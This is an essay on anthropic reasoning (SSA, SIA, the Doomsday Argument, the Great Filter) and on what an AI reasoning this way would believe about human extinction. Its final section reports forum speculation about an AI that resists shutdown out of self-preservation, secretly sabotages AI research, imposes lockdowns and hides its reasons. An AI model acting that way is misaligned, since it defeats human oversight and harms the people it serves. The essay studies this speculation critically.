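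Bostrom (2001) gives a gentler case in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under SSA, he can be almost certain that the deer will come.

Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, defends SSA against this sort of objection. He thinks backward causation would be a problem only if the earlier event could prevent the later one that supposedly caused it, which doesn't happen here. He also points out that the argument changes what we should believe, not the physical chance of an explosion. But the belief SSA recommends to Adam still seems wrong, because he has no evidence that a deer is coming, only a plan for what to do if it doesn't.

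Bostrom's own remedy begins by sampling observer-moments, which are short stretches of one observer's experience, in place of whole observers. You reason as if your present moment were a random one from its reference class. This alone changes little, as Ćirković notes, since a thousand times as many people will have roughly a thousand times as many moments. The important change is that the class can now vary with what you know at the time. In the simplest cases, the likelihood of your evidence e on a hypothesis h is

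$$P(e \mid h) = \frac{\text{moments in your class with evidence } e \text{, if } h \text{ is true}}{\text{all moments in your class, if } h \text{ is true}}$$

If your reference class contains every human moment, the denominator is a thousand times larger for 200 trillion people than for 200 billion, and the probability of the smaller total rises from 10% to 99.1%, as before. If you leave out the moments of people who know that they live much later than you, the class is the same under both hypotheses, so the likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 10%. Adam can leave out his descendants in the same way, and he then has no reason to expect a deer.

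The theory doesn't force you to choose the narrower class, so Bostrom calls the Doomsday Argument inconclusive, not refuted. He thinks we should probably reject the assumptions behind it, though, because their consequences are so odd. The class also can't be too narrow. In a large enough universe, each possible misleading observation will be made by some observer. If your class contained only moments with exactly your evidence, the fraction above would equal one on any hypothesis that allowed a single such moment, and no experiment could teach you much.

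Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. Neal (2006) objects in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts as one of us, and such a judgement shouldn't affect a forecast.

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, raises a further problem about someone who doesn't yet know their birth rank, rejects SIA, and gives the smaller total a probability of 10%. If they learn that they are not among the first 200 billion, the smaller total is impossible. If they learn that they are, Bostrom's narrow class leaves it at 10%. Their probability can therefore fall but never rise, and on average it would fall to about 1%. Someone who can predict such a fall should already have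 lowered their probability. Bostrom can answer that learning your rank changes your class, so the new probability doesn't come from the old one by Bayes's rule. That answer is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary rule for learning from evidence in the case under dispute.

### Two defences of SIA

In *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, Monton (2002) agrees with Bostrom that the presumptuous philosopher is completely unreasonable, but denies that SIA is to blame. Monton argues that the doomsday shift works without a birth rank, using any property that you know you have and that the same number of people will have on either hypothesis. One example is being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute on April 9, 2002. The chance that a random human has this property is 1 in 200 billion or 1 in 200 trillion, depending on how many humans will ever live,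 and the ratio between these chances is the same as for a birth rank. If T1 and T2 agree about how many observers there are in some suitable region, the philosopher can use such a property to cancel SIA's trillionfold preference for T2.

Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defends Bostrom and argues that Monton's argument fails. The step from humanity to the cosmos does look weak. Both hypotheses about the human future include the same Lexington in 2002. But if T2 describes a universe with a trillion times as many planets, it gives a trillion times as many chances for a town with Lexington's exact history to exist. Counting that as evidence favors T2 again.

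Adelstein takes the harder line that the philosopher's reasoning is sound and that SIA's rivals are worse. In one example, a device will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, and humanity faces few other threats. The chance of a 47 is 2%. If survival would mean a thousand times as many people, SSA raises that chance to about 95%, while SIA leaves it at 2%. SIA can make you confident that an unlikely past event led to many people, but Adelstein sees nothing unusual in inferring past events from what exists now. Nobody should be certain of SIA, so the physicists' experiment would still matter.

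Adelstein also gives a presumptuous philosopher case against SSA. In this example, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of people just like us lived in prehistory, and someone tells them their data must be wrong because it would make our place in human history surprisingly late. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses one wide reference class, but it doesn't make the bets on T4 seem any wiser. Adelstein accepts other large consequences of SIA, including that it favours theories on which every possible person exists.

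### Many civilisations

The dispute so far has mostly considered humanity alone. If we knew what fraction of all civilisations is long-lived, even SSA would give no doomsday shift for us, but we don't know it. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin's "universal doomsday" argument, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), is that our early position is evidence that long-lived civilisations are rare everywhere.

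Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out how strong that evidence is. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that become long-lived, and let each of those have R times as many people as a short-lived one. Every civilisation has the same number of people in its early period, so the chance that a random observer is in one is

$$P(\text{early} \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + f(R-1)}$$

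If every value of f is equally likely beforehand, our chance of becoming long-lived starts at 50%. After the update it is about 1/ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm. For R of a million that is about 7%, compared with one in a million in the traditional argument. The shift is milder because small values of f can offset a large R. A universe in which only a few civilisations flourish fits our early position quite well and still gives us some chance of being one of them.

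But the answer depends heavily on the prior. With two independent threats, each with a survival rate equally likely to be anything from zero to one, the chance of survival falls from 25% to about 1%. Under a prior that leaves more room for a large number of threats, and with R at a billion, the chance is about four in a million. If all civilisations must share the same fate, the traditional result holds in full. Gerig and colleagues say that SIA would cancel universal doomsday completely, but they disagree among themselves about whether to accept SIA and leave it out of their calculations.

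Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, claims to have a version that survives SIA. Simpson asks how observers are divided among civilisations, and treats this as a separate question from how many observers there are altogether. Let 𝒢 be a possible distribution of civilisation sizes, with prior π(𝒢) and mean size μ. For a person of rank r, the probability that their own civilisation has a total of N is

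$$P(N \mid r) \;\propto\; \int \frac{P(N \mid \mathcal{G})}{\mu(\mathcal{G})}\,\pi(\mathcal{G})\,d\mathcal{G} \qquad (N \geq r)$$

The factor of 1/μ favours small civilisations. The total number of observers does not appear, so Simpson concludes that SIA's preference for a larger total makes no difference. For one family of distributions, the probability is proportional to 1/N², the same curve Gott obtained. Assuming recent birth rates, Simpson converts this to a risk of about 0.2% a year and a 13% chance that humanity does not survive the 21st century.

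The conclusion depends on whether the prior fixes the total number of observers or the number of civilisations. Suppose the universe will contain 200 trillion observers, either in one civilisation or in a thousand civilisations of 200 billion. A thousand times as many people have your rank if civilisations are small, and SIA doesn't offset this because the total is the same either way. If the number of civilisations is fixed instead, larger civilisations mean more observers in total, so SIA multiplies their probability by μ, which cancels the factor of 1/μ.

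Holding the number of civilisations fixed seems much more natural than holding the total number of observers fixed. The number of civilisations depends on planets and biology, and a nuclear war on Earth wouldn't cause new ones to appear elsewhere to replace the lost observers. Simpson's version survives SIA only because its prior treats the total number of observers as independent of how large civilisations grow.

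### Neal against Brewer, Lewis and Goodman

Neal tries to do without both SSA and SIA. The usual advice in statistics is to take all your evidence into account, so Neal conditions on everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher. But he conditions only on the fact that somebody with those memories exists, not on the fact that this person is you. Brewer and colleagues also start from a person's complete memories. They then add that this person is the one selected from everybody who exists. For a total of N humans and a birth rank of k, the two likelihoods are

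$$L_{\text{Neal}}(N) = \epsilon\,\mathbb{1}(N \geq k)$$

$$L_{\text{Brewer}}(N) = \epsilon\,\mathbb{1}(N \geq k) \times \frac{1}{N}$$

Here ε is the tiny chance that the person with rank k has all your other memories, and 𝟙(N ≥ k) equals one if at least k people will live and zero otherwise. Neither likelihood includes SIA's factor of N, because your memories include your rank and so you could fill only one position in history. The likelihoods differ only in the final 1/N, the probability of being selected given that you exist. In the running example, the probability of the smaller total stays at 10% for Neal and rises to 99.1% for Brewer and colleagues.

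The extra factor amounts to a view about how your evidence reached you. Brewer and colleagues compare it to a computer simulation that may or may not produce living beings. If it does, it picks one at random and shows you that being's details. You would have seen somebody's details whether the run produced few beings or many, so seeing these particular details doesn't favour a run with many. Simpson makes a similar point with a lottery. If all you know is that a particular set of numbers has come up at some time, you shouldn't conclude that there have been a great many draws, unless you had chosen the numbers in advance.

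Brewer and colleagues want the sampling factor mainly because of the conclusion that follows in astrobiology without it. Suppose you have no idea how likely life is to arise on a suitable planet, and spread your prior evenly over many powers of ten. By Neal's method, your existence alone makes you 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand. They regard this as another case of the presumptuous philosopher problem. With the sampling factor, you learn only that observers are not so rare that there would probably be none.

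Neal doesn't find the conclusion absurd when the theories differ in the density of observers, which is the case Bostrom and Ćirković thought worst for SIA. When the theories differ in the size of the universe, he thinks we can draw no clear conclusion. In 2006 he had also considered adding a sampling step, but objected that it seems to require each person to have some unique "essence" beyond their memories, and that anyone who believes in such essences should probably accept SIA too.

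His positive argument uses companions who share all their information. Suppose a fair coin toss creates ten humans if it lands heads and a thousand if tails, along with ten Martians either way. As many humans as possible are then each paired with a Martian, and you are a human with a partner. Under SSA with a reference class of humans, you were certain to be paired given heads and had a one in a hundred chance given tails, so you are 99% sure of heads. Your partner, whose reference class is Martians, was certain to be paired either way and stays at 50%. You still disagree after sharing everything you know. By Neal's method, you both say 50%. You can also agree under SSA by putting humans and Martians in one class, but then you both say about 98%.

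Brewer and colleagues do require a wide reference class, so they can avoid the disagreement. They also accept some odd inferences that Neal thinks discredit the Doomsday Argument. For example, if you knew you were the last human alive, the factor of 1/N would be a reason to doubt that many people had lived before you. They consider this correct, but add that historical evidence would easily outweigh it in practice.

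Their claim that the choice of class makes no real difference, provided that it is wide enough, is harder to accept. It holds in the human case if you assume that humanity's share of all observers is unrelated to the number of humans. But the earlier case includes 200 quadrillion extraterrestrials who will exist whatever happens to us. If the class includes them, the sampling factor changes from 1/N to 1/(N + 200 quadrillion), which is almost the same for both human totals. The probability of the smaller total then stays at about 10%, which is also Neal's answer.

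## What each principle would have an AI believe about human extinction

If we replace those extraterrestrials with AIs, the choice of reference class matters a great deal, because the number of AIs that will ever exist may depend on what happens to humanity. It also matters whether the reasoner is a human or an AI, because Carter and Leslie worked out the argument for humans, and an AI may count as an observer but isn't human.

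Suppose an AI weighs the ordinary evidence and gives early human extinction a probability of 10%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports similar estimates from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the danger from AI at 10% to 20%, and from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Such figures don't always refer to extinction, and Hinton calls them wild guesses. Suppose also, as before, that 200 billion humans will live if extinction comes early and 200 trillion if it doesn't.

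### An AI that counts only humans

Nobody seems to have worked out this case in print. SSA applies only to members of the reference class. An AI has no birth rank among humans, so if the class contains only humans, it has nothing to update on. It can learn that its user is roughly the 117 billionth human, but such a person exists on either hypothesis. The AI therefore stays at 10%, while the user, applying the same principle to the same facts, arrives at 99.1%. Neal describes the same kind of disagreement between humans and Martians.

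The AI could make the shift on the user's behalf, by treating the user as a random draw from all of humanity, only if it could as easily have met somebody from the distant future. But an AI talks to people who are alive while it is running, so later humans are out of reach, like the heavy balls in Greenberg's urn. A language model trained on human writing might still refer to "our birth rank" and answer 99.1%, but it would be repeating a calculation that is not about its own position.

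### Counting AIs

An AI that counts only AIs does have a rank. If n of them have existed so far and N will ever exist, Gott's reasoning gives the count an even chance of ending before it doubles, and a 95% chance of ending before it reaches twenty times its present size. In general, the chance that it ends within d doublings is

$$P(N \leq 2^d n) = 1 - 2^{-d}$$

A twentyfold rise is about 4.3 doublings. If the total number of AIs that have ever existed doubled every year, the AI would be 95% confident that its kind would stop appearing within about four years. If growth slowed, the same number of doublings could take centuries.

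The deadline also depends on what counts as one AI. A company may train one model and run it in millions of conversations. The observer could be the model, the conversation or a moment of processing, and the numbers of each may not double at the same rate. Counting humans and AIs together delays the deadline at first, because the count starts with 117 billion humans, but the delay disappears once AIs outnumber them and keep multiplying.

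None of this is yet a forecast of human extinction, because people might stop building AIs and live on for millions of years, or AIs might replace us and multiply. An example shows how much this matters. It splits the AI's 10% into two made-up parts: an 8% chance that AIs replace humanity and keep multiplying, and a 2% chance that some catastrophe ends both. It also assumes a 10% chance that people give up AI and survive, which leaves 80% for a future with many people and many AIs. For simplicity, every class is either small or a thousand times larger. SSA divides a scenario's weight by a thousand wherever the class is large, and rescaling gives the following.

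| Scenario | Before SSA | A human counting humans | An AI counting AIs | An AI counting both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIs replace humanity and multiply | 8% | 79.3% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| A catastrophe ends both | 2% | 19.8% | 16.5% | 95.3% |
| People give up AI and survive | 10% | 0.1% | 82.7% | 0.5% |
| Both continue | 80% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| **Human extinction, in total** | **10%** | **99.1%** | **16.6%** | **95.7%** |

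The AI that counts only AIs in its reference class is over 99% sure that few AIs will come after it, but it thinks the most likely reason is that people will stop making them. Adding humans to the class raises its estimate of the probability of human extinction from 17% to 96%, although it has learned nothing about the world. With either class, the AI almost rules out the scenario that most worries people like Hinton, in which machines take over and spread.

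The last column also applies to a human who counts AIs as observers. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, reasons along these lines, but samples from all conscious experience and gives larger minds more weight. Without that weighting, humans would already be very unusual, because other animals outnumber us. If superintelligent AIs were conscious and came to dominate, they would have far more experience than we do, and it would be surprising to find ourselves human. Pereira concludes that we will probably never build them. But a future full of machines without experience would fit our position just as well, so the argument applies at most to conscious ones. An AI that counts itself as an observer can't dismiss future AIs so easily, since most of them would presumably be observers too.

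### SIA and simulated worlds

SIA restores the probabilities in every column of the table to those in the first, as long as the doomsday update and the SIA update use the same reference class. The AI's estimate of human extinction goes back to 10%, and it has no reason to expect AI to end either.

An AI that accepts the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) must give extra weight to any hypothesis on which more observers share its present evidence. Suppose it allows one chance in a million that a later civilisation will run a trillion simulated copies of it, each with exactly the inputs it has now. SIA multiplies those odds by about a trillion, to about a million to one in favour. The AI should then be almost certain that it is one of the copies. Its birth rank can't cancel this, because every copy has the same evidence about its rank. This is a more pressing worry for an AI than for a human,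 because an AI is already software and somebody could copy it along with everything it has read.

If the AI accepts this, it should believe that some civilisation must have lasted long enough to run the simulations, though its members could be AIs that replaced their makers. The world the AI seems to live in may also end early. Simulating a civilisation spread across a galaxy would take far more computing power than simulating one still on its home planet, so most simulations might stop before anybody in them reaches another star.

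### Grace's late barrier

SIA also has its own doomsday argument, which Katja Grace (2010) based on the absence of visible aliens in *SIA doomsday*. None of the vast number of stars seems to have produced a civilisation that spread across space. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter. The filter might lie behind us, if life or intelligence hardly ever gets started, or ahead of us, if many civilisations reach our stage and almost none get much further. SIA favours a filter ahead of us, because far more observers would then be in our position.

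A simple model shows how much SIA lowers our estimated chance of expanding into space. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu splits the filter into two steps. Let p be the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that such a civilisation then expands. Suppose we infer from the empty sky that p × q is about one in ten billion, and we know so little about p that every power of ten from one in ten billion up to one is equally likely. On average, q is then about 4%. SIA multiplies the weight of each value of p by p, because the number of civilisations at our stage is proportional to p. This gives a 90% chance that p is above one in ten, in which case q is below one in a billion. The average q falls to about two in a billion.

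It may seem odd that SIA cancels one doomsday argument and produces another. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, which Grace expanded from a page of her thesis, explains the difference. Let m be the number of observers who might be you, given what you know, and N the total. SSA gives a likelihood of m/N, and SIA adds a factor of N:

$$\frac{m}{N} \times N = m$$

In the ordinary Doomsday Argument, m is always one, because only one person has your birth rank, so the probabilities don't change. In the filter argument, m differs enormously between hypotheses, because they imply different numbers of civilisations that have reached our stage. The thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) finds that SIA and Neal's method reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, and that SSA can raise it too, depending partly on the choice of reference class.

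The argument led Hanson to write, in *Very Bad News*, of drastically raising his estimate of existential risk and being far more eager to improve refuges. But a late barrier need not kill anybody, since it may be that travel between stars is too hard. Xu quotes an example by Olson and Ord in which you think it equally likely that civilisations can expand at 10% or 90% of the speed of light. SIA makes you 99.9% sure of the slower speed, because slower expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many civilisations like ours. If our AI were 90% sure of a late barrier, and thought half of the possible late barriers were fatal, its estimate of extinction would rise from 10% to at least 45%. If it thought slow or impossible travel was by far the most likely barrier, its estimate might hardly change.

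The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, then objected in *SIA won't doom you* that it leaves out time. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, and how much we can infer from an empty sky depends on when we look. If civilisations were only now beginning to appear, we would need no barrier to explain why none had arrived. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* offers another reply to Grace's argument. It calculates that under SIA we should be almost certain to meet other civilisations if we leave the galaxy, and that, on average, 95% of the reachable universe will already be colonised by the time we get there. On that reading, many civilisations expand but are too far away to have reached us.

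Simulations are a more serious problem for Grace's argument, because they add far more observers. Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, supposes that an expanding civilisation could simulate a trillion times as many observers in our apparent position, per galaxy, as would exist in a universe of short-lived civilisations. By Grace's own reasoning, SIA then makes the universe in which some civilisations expand more probable. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which statistically models how civilisations spread, likewise finds that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations of people like us.

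This seems right about the universe as a whole. But an AI may care most about the case in which it isn't simulated, because its choices would then have the largest effects. If it considers only that case, Grace's argument for a late barrier applies again.

### Why the barrier would probably not be AI

Grace also gave a reason to think that the late barrier isn't AI. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, report her argument that a powerful AI would be better than its makers at crossing space, so if such AIs were common, we would expect them to have spread. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* applies this to an AI that wipes out the civilisation that built it. That AI would itself be expanding, lasting life, so it would not explain why we see no sign of such life. The more confident you are that the barrier lies ahead, the less you should expect AI to be the main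 danger.

Grace's point covers only AIs that expand. An AI could kill its makers and then stay at home, either because it had no use for distant resources or because it broke down afterwards. A weaker reply is that we wouldn't see AIs spreading at almost the speed of light, because they would arrive almost as soon as their light did. This doesn't help much, because if such fast AIs were common, they would have taken most planets long ago, and most civilisations that found themselves alone would have appeared much earlier in the history of the universe than ours did.

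The conclusion follows within that limit, but it is uncomfortably strong. In the two-step model, the chance that anything from Earth expands, including AIs that replace us, falls to about two in a billion. Someone who believed this would dismiss the danger of an expanding AI without examining any AI system, much as the presumptuous philosopher dismissed the physicists' experiment. Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument probably makes Grace's point about AI moot. It removes the reason to doubt expansion, and SIA then favours powerful AI, because powerful AI would make it easier to run huge numbers of simulations.

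### What an AI might do about it

Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong have speculated about how an AI might act on such beliefs. An AI that expected AIs to end soon and wanted to survive might treat people as a threat because they could shut it down. It might also try to prevent the creation of other AIs, believing that they use up a limited number of places. A well-meaning AI that counted humans and AIs together could also be dangerous. It might search obsessively for hidden pathogens, impose lockdowns or secretly sabotage AI research, and hide its reasons to avoid a panic.

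The last column of the table suggests why reasonable precautions might not satisfy the AI. If they cut the chance of a shared catastrophe from 2% to 0.2%, the AI would still put the chance of human extinction at about 69%. But preventing other AIs would be a mistake even under SSA, because the AI could stop expecting a catastrophe while the pathogen remained just as likely to arrive, in the same way that Adam's plan doesn't make a deer appear.

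Accepting SIA would not by itself lead an AI to decide that microbes are conscious and neglect people to look after them, which is another feared scenario. If counting microbes multiplies the number of observers by 10²⁹, SIA favours their being conscious by that factor. But the AI knows that it isn't a microbe, and the chance of that is lower by about the same factor if microbes are conscious. The two factors cancel, as they do for birth rank.

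The forum writers present all this as speculation to start a discussion. One estimates the added risk of catastrophe at 0.1% by multiplying eight guesses, including a 10% chance that the argument under SSA is valid for AIs and a 40% chance that the AI has a strong drive to preserve itself. That writer calls the figure illustrative and says it could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The estimate also leaves out the risk from an AI that accepts the argument by mistake, which could happen whether or not the argument is valid. No published experiment seems to have tested how current language models respond to the Doomsday Argument, or whether their responses affect what they do.

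Even a clear answer about what an AI should believe about extinction would not settle how it would act. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory doesn't assign probabilities to being one observer or another. The agent uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and makes the choice that would best serve its values if every agent in the same position made it. In a post, Xu favors approaches of this kind over SIA.

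In the running example, imagine that an AI can buy a ticket for somebody alive today. The ticket pays that person a dollar if only 200 billion humans ever live. Let x be the highest price worth paying out of the person's own money. If the AI wants the total welfare of all humans to be as high as possible, a dollar counts the same in either world, so

$$0.1(1-x) = 0.9x, \qquad x = 0.10$$

If it cares about average welfare instead, a dollar raises the average a thousand times as much when there are a thousand times fewer people to divide it among:

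$$\frac{0.1(1-x)}{200\text{ billion}} = \frac{0.9x}{200\text{ trillion}}, \qquad x \approx 0.991$$

The first AI will pay up to 10 cents, as if it accepted SIA, and the second will pay up to 99 cents, as if it accepted SSA, although both agree that the ordinary probability of early extinction is 10%. When an AI doesn't know which of several copies it is, its bets can similarly depend on whether it cares about the other copies.

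The same method changes what an AI should do about simulations. Suppose an original AI and a trillion simulated copies of it will all make the same choice. Each copy can save one simulated life before its world is switched off, while the original can decide whether 200 trillion people get to live. An AI that valued all these lives equally and cared about the total should act mainly for the sake of the original's world, where its choice affects 200 times as many lives as in all the simulations combined.
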